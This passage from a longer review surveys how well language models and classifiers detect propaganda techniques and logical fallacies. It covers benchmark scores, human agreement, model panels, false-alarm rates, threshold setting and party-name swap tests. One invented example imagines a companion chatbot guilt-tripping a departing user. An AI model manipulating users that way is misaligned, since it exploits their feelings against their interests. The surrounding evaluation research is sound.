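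A fairer comparison is with systems that had to both find and name techniques. The best entry in an earlier competition of that kind reached an F1 of 0.25, according to *SemEval-2020 Task 11*. Jose and Greenstadt also included the gated classifier that Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019, which also searched for phrases. It averaged 0.14 on the six techniques, slightly below GPT-4. So most of the well-known gap comes from the choice of baseline.

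GPT-4 still performed poorly. With no worked example in the prompt, it found 46% of the passages that annotators had marked as doubt, but fewer than 5% of its doubt flags matched their labels. Jose and Greenstadt reasonably wonder whether the models were finding real propaganda that the annotators had missed, since trained annotators working alone missed a lot. But missed cases can't explain precision that low. Even if the annotators had overlooked as many cases of doubt as they marked, and GPT-4 had found all of those, only about 14% of its flags would have been right.

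### Television news

Two years later, a prompted model did about as well as people on a related task. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, studied how six American stations express political slant. They split transcripts into segments of about 800 words, or five minutes of airtime, and asked GPT-4o which of eight features each segment contained. Six were criticising, supporting or blaming either the Democrats or the Republicans, and the other two were inflammatory language and fact-based reporting. The eight features are signs of partisanship, and only inflammatory language comes close to a technique on the propaganda lists.

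Three trained research assistants labelled 250 segments, and the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with the assistants' majority vote. F1 ranged from 0.71 for criticism of Republican views to 0.85 for blaming Democrats, and was 0.73 for inflammatory language. Precision was higher than recall on all eight features, so GPT-4o missed more instances than it wrongly flagged. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it told the model to mark a feature only if it was substantially present, not just mentioned once. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern when flagging doubt.

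The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o agreed with the assistants as well as the assistants agreed with each other. They used a bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much a difference could vary by chance, and found no statistically significant difference for any feature (p-values between 0.49 and 0.74). This is good evidence against a huge gap, but it doesn't prove that the model and the people were equally reliable, since 250 segments may be too few to reveal a moderate gap. To show equality, a study would need to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then rule out anything bigger.

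GPT-4o missed more of the rhetoric that favours the left in all three comparisons, which the averages don't show. It caught 75% of the segments that criticised Democratic views but 61% of those that criticised Republican views, and 79% of the support for Republicans but 62% of the support for Democrats. It was also slightly better at catching blame aimed at Democrats. If this pattern held across the whole archive, it would exaggerate one of the study's main findings, that Fox News uses partisan rhetoric more than MSNBC does. But the sample is small and the segments differ in more than their politics, so this isn't a test of political bias. GPT-4o's separate scores for overall slant, from liberal to conservative, also matched the assistants' closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

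### Why the scores are so far apart

Both models date from 2024, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.85 doesn't reflect two years of progress. The biggest change was the task. To get credit for a phrase, a model must find the right few words among perhaps a thousand, whereas for a television segment it only has to detect that five minutes of talk contain a lot of criticism of one party, no matter which sentence it relies on.

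Two studies used the Propaganda Techniques Corpus in an easier format and got much higher scores. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect six techniques. When they switched from finding phrases to deciding whether a sentence contained a technique, F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Council of LLMs*, prompted models to say whether a sentence used any technique at all, and GPT-4o scored 0.73.

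| Test | What the system had to do | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jose and Greenstadt, GPT-4 | Find the phrases that use a technique | 0.16 |
| Same test, 2019 classifier | Find the phrases that use a technique | 0.14 |
| Same test, 2020 winner | Name the technique in a marked passage | 0.67 |
| Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o | Say whether a sentence uses any technique | 0.73 |
| Dutta and colleagues, GPT-4o | Say whether 800 words contain a feature | 0.71–0.85 |

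These scores aren't strictly comparable, partly because Sharma and colleagues average F1 over the propaganda and non-propaganda classes. But their order makes sense, since the scores rise as the systems have less to locate.

The use of newer models doesn't explain much of the gap either. Sharma and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on the same news sentences. GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, almost the same as GPT-4o, and o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.68. GPT-5 scored 0.657 on the different texts that Kmainasi and colleagues used. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better. A clean test would run one old model and one new one on the same articles in each format.

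Another advantage of the television study was that its categories came from GPT-4o's own explanations. Dutta and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to score segments for partisanship and explain each score. They then read the explanations and drew the eight features from patterns in them. GPT-4o was therefore looking for things it already tended to mention, whereas the propaganda techniques were not chosen to suit a language model.

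The other is the choice of segments. The researchers spread the 250 across the whole range of partisanship scores, so the sample contained far more partisan material than ordinary television, which tends to raise F1. They trained a smaller neural network to imitate GPT-4o because labelling all 3.5 million segments with GPT-4o would have cost too much. On the 250 chosen segments, this network scored at least 0.71 against the human labels for every feature. On a more ordinary sample, where only about 10% of segments contained inflammatory language, it scored 0.57 for that feature against GPT-4o's labels. The researchers attribute the lower score to the feature's rarity, which is probably the main reason.

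Memorisation seems not to have helped GPT-4o score slant. Its training data, which ended in October 2023, could have included text about earlier broadcasts, but its scores matched the assistants' equally well on later ones. This check is harder to do with the propaganda corpus, because its articles all date from 2017 to 2019.

### Which techniques detectors get right

A detector can do well on average across techniques but very poorly on one of them. Jose and colleagues checked for this before using their detector to study propaganda written by language models. They asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to write news articles from short thesis statements. One prompt asked for neutral reporting and another for propaganda meant to manipulate the reader. Three annotators then marked the techniques in 200 of these articles without seeing the detector's labels. Annotator A read all 200, and B and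 C read 100 each.

The researchers counted how often each technique appeared in each article, with four or more uses as the top category. They compared the counts using a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Technique | Between people | Between detector and people |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
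| Name calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

Loaded language was the only category where the detector clearly agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. Even there, matching counts are weaker evidence than matching spans, because the detector and the annotator could each mark three sentences in an article but choose different ones.

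Jose and colleagues dropped doubt from the rest of their analysis because agreement was so low. The detector's agreement with annotator C was barely better than chance. The researchers read its flags and found that it mostly marked questions. A detector could reasonably learn to do this from news articles, where doubt often appears as a question, but this approach misses doubt expressed as a statement. The annotators also disagreed with each other about doubt more than about any other category. Clearer instructions might have helped, since Ramponi and colleagues' annotators, who had a list of the visible signs of doubt, agreed on it more than on any other category.

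The detector's scores on the original news corpus did little to predict these problems. Flag-waving had the highest F1 of the six techniques there, at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for loaded language. But on Llama's articles, the detector agreed with people much more on loaded language than on flag-waving. It reacted to phrases such as "our state" and flagged a sentence that offered prayers after an earthquake. A detector needs to be checked again on each new kind of text, however well it did on the old one.

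The same researchers built a second detector that judges whole articles as propaganda or not, and its results look far better. Its kappa with the three annotators was between 0.86 and 0.97, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 among the annotators. But half the prompts asked for manipulation and half for strict neutrality, which leaves few borderline cases. The same annotators had also labelled 481 of the 844 articles used to build the detector, so it may have learned their labelling habits. The technique detector learned from other annotators' labels, which may partly explain why it did worse.

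Developers who want to check a chatbot's replies should be careful with both results. The researchers checked only Llama's articles by hand, but they also applied the detectors to articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3. They report that GPT-4o used appeal to fear about four times as often as human propagandists. A gap that large could be real even if the detectors make a fair number of errors, but a gap of 20% might not be.

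These articles were also written to order, and conversation is a different kind of text. Suppose a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "I suppose I'll just wait here alone." The sentence contains none of the six techniques, and whether it is manipulative depends on what the user said before and what the chatbot is for. A high score on news articles therefore doesn't show that a model can flag manipulation in dialogue. The model would need to be scored on dialogue, and that score compared with human agreement on dialogue, such as the kappa of 0.43 for the *Survivor* conversations.

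### A panel of models

Using several models might compensate for the mistakes of one. Sharma and colleagues tried this on 200 sentences from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and 200 tweets by journalists at politically biased outlets. Human labelers had marked half of each set as propaganda. The researchers averaged three runs of every test.

Used alone on the news sentences, the three OpenAI models had high recall and much lower precision. They flagged 91% to 96% of the propaganda, but also 42% to 55% of the other sentences. They most often labeled these false alarms as loaded language, followed by name calling and doubt. On tweets, GPT-4o was more balanced, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.73.

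The researchers read the disagreements and sorted them into three kinds. In some, the model's flag was defensible. It flagged "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as doubt, and a human annotator could easily have done the same. In others, the model stretched a definition, for instance by treating a firearms expert's question about a shooting as an appeal to authority. Other flags were absurd, such as when one model marked an invitation to complete a poll as loaded language because the website's name, Freedom Outpost, contains the word "freedom". Sharma and colleagues don't say how common each kind was, so we can't tell from the examples how much of the low precision is due to errors in the human labels.

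For the panel, three models first labelled each sentence separately and wrote a short justification. Each model then read all three answers, without knowing which model had written which, and labelled the sentence again. The researchers instructed it to judge for itself rather than treat the answers as votes. They ran one panel of OpenAI models and one of open models, which anyone can download. The table gives each model's F1 before and after it read the panel's answers.

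| Model | News, alone | News, after panel | Tweets, alone | Tweets, after panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

In both panels, the weakest model improved and the other two got worse. The best score after the discussion was always below the best score of a model working alone. With only 200 sentences, chance could move any of these scores by about six points, so the individual differences are unreliable, but the pattern is the same in all four comparisons.

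The models got worse mostly because they flagged more. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 20% of the non-propaganda tweets on its own and 45% after reading the other models' answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a panel is only as good as its members. The justifications may also have hurt accuracy. A model can support a flag by pointing to a word and quoting a definition, but it has little to cite when it finds nothing wrong, so the case for flagging may look stronger than it is.

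The best result came when the researchers gave GPT-4o two human annotators' labels for the tweets and asked it to make the final decision. Its F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.76 alone and 0.71 after the panel of models. But a third person had settled the reference labels by consolidating the same two annotators' work, so GPT-4o had received many of the answers it was scored against. The test also doesn't show how well the two people would have done without the model. Human labels didn't guarantee a good result either, since QwQ-32B received the same ones and scored only 0.66.

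In a second version, one annotator was human, the other was GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o made the decision. Sharma and colleagues report an F1 of 0.79. However, their separate recall figures for propaganda and non-propaganda imply an accuracy of about 76%, the same as GPT-4o alone, so one set of numbers must be wrong. A better test would use human annotators who had no part in writing the reference labels, and would compare the mixed team with those people working on their own.

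### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

A majority vote among models that don't discuss their answers helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each label 80% of sentences correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If all three make exactly the same errors, accuracy stays at 80%.

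Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10 sentences in every 100 fool all three models, and that each model makes its other 10 mistakes independently among the remaining 90. They now share half of their errors:

| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| How often all three agree | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 98.5% | 86% | 80% |

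The last two rows matter most to someone who has no human labels. As the models share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. When three models agreed on 73% of sentences, one in seven of those unanimous labels was wrong, yet a newspaper without human labels might find that level of agreement reassuring.

Propaganda detectors seem to share many of their errors. The organisers of the 2020 competition combined the entries by majority vote on the task of naming a technique. The best single system was right 62.1% of the time, and the vote peaked at 63.6% with the top three systems. If those three had made independent errors, the vote would have been right at least 66% of the time. Adding more systems, up to twenty, brought no further gain, though twenty decent systems with independent errors would have done far better than three. The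 organisers found the peak by looking at the test results, so even the small gain is probably an overestimate.

In a starker example, Jurkiewicz and colleagues trained several variants of one model, each about 72% accurate, and averaged the probabilities from five of them. The combination reached 75%. A majority vote of five models that were each 72% accurate and made independent errors would have reached 86%. The variants started from the same RoBERTa model and learned from the same articles, so it isn't surprising that they got the same passages wrong.

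These were small fine-tuned systems, and large models from different companies might have more varied weaknesses. But companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and large models also show signs of shared errors. In the false alarms that Sharma and colleagues examined, loaded language was the most common label from both the OpenAI models and the open ones. The open models also made some errors of their own, such as flagging causal oversimplification where people saw nothing wrong.

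Taking a vote among one model's repeated answers has the same problem, because voting can remove random errors but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Jose and Greenstadt had GPT-4 answer several times and kept the most common answer. This scored 0.16, compared with 0.15 for a single answer to a prompt with one worked example.

Dutta and colleagues repeated their television analysis with four other models, from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, chosen partly for their different political leanings. The main findings held for all four, though Grok's scores were more extreme than GPT-4o's, and Gemini's were more moderate. The researchers also checked each model's slant scores against the human labels, which is much stronger evidence than agreement among the models. The models and the three assistants could still share a bias, as the researchers note.

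Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong by any single answer key, so those items are good ones for people to check. People also need to check a random sample of the items on which every model agrees, because any errors that all the models share will be among those items.

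## Measuring false alarms

A false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless examples the testers chose. A model that flags almost no recipes or weather reports might still flag half of all heated but fair political arguments. To detect this, testers need hard negatives, which are examples that look manipulative but aren't. For fallacies, a hard negative is a sound argument with the same form as a bad one. Citing a climatologist on the climate and citing a talk-show host on it are both appeals to authority, but only the second is a fallacy.

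### Sound arguments that share a fallacy's form

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, checked whether existing tests contain such arguments. They used the philosopher Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, each with critical questions that a sound argument must be able to answer. For an appeal to expert opinion, one question is whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field. A model that only recognises the pattern can't distinguish an appeal to the climatologist, who is such an expert, from an appeal to the talk-show host, who isn't.

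The researchers examined four fallacy benchmarks: CoCoLoFa (comments on news articles), a collection of Reddit threads, Argotario and MAFALDA. Each puts everything not labelled as a fallacy into a single "valid" or "none" class. Two annotators read 183 items from these classes and found only three sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest were other kinds of argument or weren't arguments at all. In the Argotario sample, 65% were fragments, questions, off-topic remarks and similar items. A model can classify most of these items correctly without judging whether an argument is sound.

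Singh and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote an argument with the same conclusion and scheme, and a similar length and tone, but one that answered the critical question. A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that didn't follow the scheme or had changed the conclusion, which left 655 based on CoCoLoFa.

The researchers then tested a classifier they had made by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on CoCoLoFa. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's valid comments but 58.9% of the constructed arguments. The gap was larger when they trained and tested it on Reddit instead, at 5.7% against 62.0%.

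A control test gave good evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise argument schemes and was not just confused by machine-written arguments. The researchers had Gemini write a second argument on each topic with a different scheme. If the original comment misused an authority, for example, the control might make a well-supported prediction about consequences, which resembles a slippery slope. A classifier that was merely confused should call both new arguments "appeal to authority" about equally often. This one gave the original fallacy's label to the matched arguments, which kept the original scheme, 40.9 percentage points more often than to the controls. It labelled 85.9% of the controls with the fallacy whose scheme they did use, and only 0.4% with the original one.

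The control arguments are another reason to be careful with the 58.9% figure. The classifier flagged 93.5% of them, far more than the matched arguments. Some of those flags were right, since human annotators judged only 31 of a sample of 40 controls to be sound. But even if the classifier flagged every unsound control, it must also have flagged about nine in ten of the sound ones. Gemini's instructions may explain part of the difference, because they told it to make each control's scheme easy to identify, which probably produced more stereotyped arguments. The false positive rate on constructed text therefore depends a lot on how the text is constructed. Singh and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the rates to expect in real use.

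Two checks suggest that the problem is still real. Three annotators who hadn't seen the classifier's answers judged 72 of the matched arguments and confirmed 67 as valid. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments based on CoCoLoFa (57%). The researchers also searched the original benchmarks for sound, human-written arguments that share a fallacy's scheme, and ended up with 13. The classifier flagged seven of these (54%), compared with 21 of 110 arguments of other kinds (19%). Because the sample of 13 is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%.

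### What happened with prompted models

Singh and colleagues gave the same items to three general-purpose models with reasoning switched off. In the first prompt, they listed eight fallacies and asked the model to pick one or answer "none". In the second, they asked only whether the argument contained a fallacy, yes or no. The last column shows how much more often, under the second prompt, each model flagged the constructed arguments than the benchmark's own comments.

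| Model | Benchmark's valid comments flagged | Constructed arguments flagged | Gap with the yes-or-no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

With the list of eight fallacies, the two Claude models made more errors on the constructed arguments than on the ordinary comments, but the gap was much smaller than the classifier's. Qwen showed no real difference. With the yes-or-no prompt, all three models flagged the ordinary comments more often than the constructed arguments. Singh and colleagues' explanation is that having to name a fallacy makes a model less likely to flag a comment that fits none of the eight. Some of the extra flags may also have been correct, because CoCoLoFa covers only those eight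 fallacies and a comment labelled "none" could contain another, such as a personal attack.

The researchers put more weight on the finding that all three models gave the original fallacy's label to the matched arguments more often than to the controls, by 25.5 to 45.6 points. But this is better evidence of the kind of mistake the models make than of how often they make it. When Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged a matched argument, it named the fallacy with the same form about four times in five. A model with far fewer false alarms could still make the same kind of mistake whenever it erred. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, had a smaller gap than Haiku 4.5, and stronger models, or these three with reasoning switched on, may do better still.

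A public competition provides a test that doesn't depend on Gemini's writing. For Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers chose non-fallacious Reddit comments whose reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged 26.2% of these, compared with 16.3% of ordinary valid Reddit comments and 42.9% of the arguments Gemini wrote to match Reddit fallacies. Touché (2026) reports that the best entry working from the original comments caught 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments. The organisers' own baseline, a prompted language model, flagged 77% of both, so its flags didn't help distinguish fallacies from sound arguments.

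Touché also offered an "enhanced" version of the comments, on which the best entry scored 0.957 instead of 0.807. However, the organisers had used the correct labels to rewrite those comments and make the fallacy or scheme more explicit. Even a classifier based only on word frequencies reached 0.88, which suggests that the rewriting revealed many of the labels.

### Training on matched pairs

Hard negatives can also help fix a detector. An earlier study, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), added 703 pairs of similar arguments to a classifier's training data. In one pair, the sound argument is that a plant died because it got no sunlight for two weeks, and the fallacious one is that rock music must have killed the plant because it died shortly after someone played the music. GPT-4 wrote the pairs, and people checked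 them.

The test set had 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the valid ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which often appear in fallacies too. Before the extra training, the classifier flagged 64% of the valid arguments, including one that said studies link exercise to heart health, so the writer should go to the gym more. Afterwards it flagged 26.7%, and its recall rose from 84% to 95%. Its F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test rose only from 86.2% to 86.6%, so anyone looking only at that benchmark would have missed the improvement. Singh trained each version only once, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

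*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) reports that classifiers for sexism and hate speech had higher false positive rates after training on similarly edited examples. The suggested reason is that the classifiers learned to rely on key features, such as words for a social group, regardless of context. Developers who add matched pairs therefore need to measure false alarms again on separate hard negatives.

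Rewording a prompt made at least as much difference in Singh's test. With the prompt "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", Llama-3.3-70B flagged 74% of the valid arguments and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged 54%. With a prompt that briefly defined "valid" and "fallacious" and told the models to classify the argument as one or the other, the rates fell to 18.7% and 9.3%, and both models still caught at least 98% of the fallacies. Both also had fewer false alarms with this prompt than the fine-tuned classifier. Singh argues that the classifier is safer because users phrase their questions unpredictably. That matters for a chatbot, but the developer of a flagger usually writes one prompt for all users.

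### Charged words

Propaganda detectors make a similar mistake with vocabulary. Stähelin and colleagues compared the words in tweets that their four models classified correctly with those in tweets the models misclassified. Non-propaganda tweets in both groups were full of words like "Ukraine", "Russia" and "war", but the ones mistaken for propaganda also contained more charged terms, such as "Nazi", "genocide", "terrorist" and "destroy", as well as insults and campaign hashtags. Before fine-tuning, the models flagged criticism of other people's rhetoric as well as neutral reporting that contained such words.

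A model might rely on these words because manipulative messages do use them. "Nazi" was the most common word in the tweets that one model, Qwen3-14B, correctly classified as attempts to delegitimise an opponent. But reporters also need the word when they cover a government that accuses its enemies of being Nazis.

The researchers also found that, without fine-tuning, models produced more false alarms when the prompt asked for the main technique and then the broad category than when it asked for the category directly. Once a model had named a technique, it tended to choose a propaganda category as well.

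Fine-tuning sharply reduced the false alarms on neutral reporting and also largely fixed this problem. The fine-tuned models rarely assigned a technique to non-propaganda, even when asked for the technique first. Most of the remaining false alarms were on very polarised tweets, such as explicit claims of genocide or accusations that someone was a neo-Nazi. Stähelin and colleagues note that human annotators also tend to disagree about such cases.

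These results come from counting words, so they don't prove that the charged words caused the errors. A direct test would be to replace "Nazi" with a milder word in the same tweet and check whether the flag disappears. The training and test tweets also came from the same collection about the war in Ukraine. The models may have learned what ordinary reporting on that war looks like, which might not help them judge tweets about an election or an epidemic.

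### Quoted and condemned manipulation

People who quote manipulation to report or condemn it are especially likely to be flagged by mistake, because they repeat the words a flagger is meant to detect. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them. Someone who writes that a vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, while someone who quotes it to say it is wrong mentions it.

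Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can make this distinction. They used 1,826 pairs, each containing a hateful or false statement and a reply that challenged it. The statement and reply usually shared a short phrase. GPT-4 wrongly classified 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. An older classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation, so it was probably classifying by topic.

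The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. It mistook mentions for uses in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it misclassified this way, compared with 4.5% of those it classified correctly. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced the errors.

These tests covered hate speech and misinformation, not manipulation, and newer models may do better. But the same problem is likely to affect the flagging of persuasion techniques, perhaps more so, because a technique label attaches to particular words. In the invented sentence "The minister called the protesters 'vermin' and later apologised", the label "name calling" is accurate for "vermin", but the insult is the minister's, and a reader who sees the highlight might blame the journalist. A good test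 would include the minister's original statement, a neutral report of it and a reply condemning it, and would check that the flagger attributes the technique to the minister each time.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When manipulation is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is modest. Suppose a flagger with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate checks 10,000 sentences, of which 5% are manipulative. It would correctly flag 400 sentences and wrongly flag 950, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

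- Of the 500 manipulative sentences, it flags 400.
- Of the 9,500 others, it flags 950.

The flagger raises 1,350 flags, of which 400 are correct, so its precision is about 30%. At a base rate of 1%, precision falls to about 7%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 sentences. The flagger is no worse at judging individual sentences, but fewer of them are manipulative, so false alarms make up a larger share of its flags.

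In general, with recall R, false positive rate F and base rate B:

precision = R × B / (R × B + F × (1 − B))

This formula also gives the false positive rate a tool needs. For at least half its flags to be right, a tool with 80% recall needs a false positive rate of at most 4.2% when the base rate is 5%, and at most 0.8% when the base rate is 1%. For nine in ten of its flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, it must wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless sentences.

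None of the systems above comes close to that on hard examples. The OpenAI models that Sharma and colleagues tested flagged about half of the harmless news sentences, so at a base rate of 5%, only 8% to 10% of their flags would be correct.

Errors also add up over a long text. With a false positive rate of 10%, an article of 40 fair sentences would get four wrong flags on average. If the errors were independent, only about 1.5% of such articles would get none.

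Test sets usually hide this problem because so much of their content is manipulative. Half of the tweets in Stähelin and colleagues' test set were propaganda. Sahitaj and colleagues count 4,534 propaganda tweets, or about 15%, in the full collection of 30,000 that those tweets came from. That collection was about a war with a great deal of propaganda, so ordinary posts probably contain much less.

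A flagger's false positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless text. Suppose a flagger wrongly flags 60% of sound arguments that share a fallacy's form, but only 5% of other harmless items. If such arguments make up 2% of the harmless items in the test, the overall false positive rate is 6.1%. In a debate forum where they make up 30% of harmless items, the rate is 21.5%. A developer who accurately reports the 6.1% test result could therefore mislead the forum's moderators.

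### Setting a threshold

F1 can't show where to set the threshold. In the Touché competition, two entries had similar F1 scores for finding fallacies, 0.74 and 0.72. The first caught 92% of the fallacies but wrongly flagged 55% of the sound arguments, while the second caught 64% and wrongly flagged 13%. If those rates held for 10,000 sentences with a base rate of 5%, the first would catch about 144 more manipulative sentences and raise about 4,000 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if missing a manipulative sentence were at least 28 times as bad as raising a false alarm. (Ordinary sentences are easier than Touché's, so the real ratio would probably be lower.)

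A better approach starts from the costs. Suppose that a sentence has a probability p of being manipulative. Not flagging it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. So the tool should flag the sentence when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In a private reading aid, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. If the reader thinks a miss is five times as bad, the tool should flag any text whose probability of being manipulative is above 1/6, or about 17%. When removal is automatic, a false alarm silences someone who did nothing wrong. If a wrongful removal is 20 times as bad as a miss, the tool should remove text only when that probability is above 20/21, or about 95%.

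The table applies these penalties to 10,000 sentences, 500 of them manipulative. The thresholds and penalties are invented. For the reading aid, the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss. For removal, it is 20 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss.

| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Cost for a reading aid | Cost for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 475 | 2,375 | 25 | 2,500 | 47,525 |
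| Middle | 400 | 950 | 100 | 1,450 | 19,100 |
| High | 150 | 19 | 350 | 1,769 | 730 |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 | 500 |

The middle threshold is best for the reading aid, even though 70% of its flags are wrong. For automatic removal, it is best to remove nothing. Even at the high threshold, where precision is 89%, about one removal in nine would be wrongful, which is too many given the weight assigned here to each kind of error.

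The two uses also differ in whom the mistakes harm. Someone using a reading aid is affected by both false alarms and misses, and can adjust the balance between them with a slider, as Prta's users could. When a platform removes posts, false alarms hurt the people whose posts are wrongly removed, while misses hurt the people who read manipulative posts. The platform has to decide how much weight to give each group's harm, and averaging that harm can hide false alarms that fall mostly on one political side.

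The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a model's score often isn't. Even an accurate score becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of manipulation in a test set where half the items are manipulative. If only 5% of items are manipulative where the tool runs, the same score means a chance of about 32%. Someone has to check the scores against labelled examples from that setting.

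Showing that a tool is safe enough for automatic removal also takes many harmless examples. If a tool raises no false alarms on n independent harmless examples, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. No false alarms on the 150 valid arguments in Singh's test would therefore show only that the rate was below about 2%. The high threshold in the table has a false positive rate of 0.2%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 1,500 harmless examples with no false alarms.

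## Testing whether flags depend on who is speaking

A flagger often receives information about the source along with the text, such as the account name on a social network or the outlet and author of a newspaper article. If the flag changes when only that information changes, the flag depends on the speaker as well as the words. To measure this with a swap test, the tester shows the flagger each text twice, changes only the source information, and counts how often the flag changes.

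### A worked example

Suppose a tester collects 200 political statements, such as "They have betrayed every working family in this country." The flagger sees each one under the name of party A and, in a separate request, under the name of party B:

| | Flagged under B | Not flagged under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged under A | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Not flagged under A | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

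The flag rate is 40% under party A and 30% under party B, a gap of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 16). The standard paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the 40 statements whose answers changed with the party name, because the other 160 don't contribute to the gap. If the names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in 1,000 tries (p = 0.002). Chance is therefore a poor explanation.

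The gap can be small even when many answers change. If 20 statements had changed each way, the gap would be zero, but a fifth of the answers would still have changed. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) reports a test of fake-news verdicts that changed only the gender in the speaker's job title. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, changed its verdict on about 23% of statements, in no clear direction, while other models' changes leaned one way.

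Some answers would change even if the party stayed the same, because models vary from run to run. The tester should also run the party A version twice and count the changes. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested whether models doubt a post because of its author's job, and also varied the author's star sign and favourite colour as a further control. If a model reacts as strongly to a star sign as to a job, its reaction to the job is weak evidence of prejudice.

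The statements also have to make sense under each name. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders under each leader's name, but a post written on behalf of the government could only come from Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister. A keyword check marked 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name, and it missed more cases than it caught. A model may change its answer because the attribution is absurd, so testers should report results for plausible attributions separately.

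### The party-label experiment

In an early swap test with party names, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated with language models an experiment that the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer had run on human coders. It used the same 200 statements about immigration, taken from Austrian election manifestos. Each statement appeared in five versions, one with no party and four that each named a party: the Greens, the Social Democrats (centre-left), the People's Party (centre-right) or the Freedom Party (far right). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old, labelled every version ten times as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The researchers kept each model's most common answer for each version.

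Compared with giving no party name, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the Social Democrats made one 6.7 points more likely. Naming the Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The human coders had reacted only to the two parties at the extremes.

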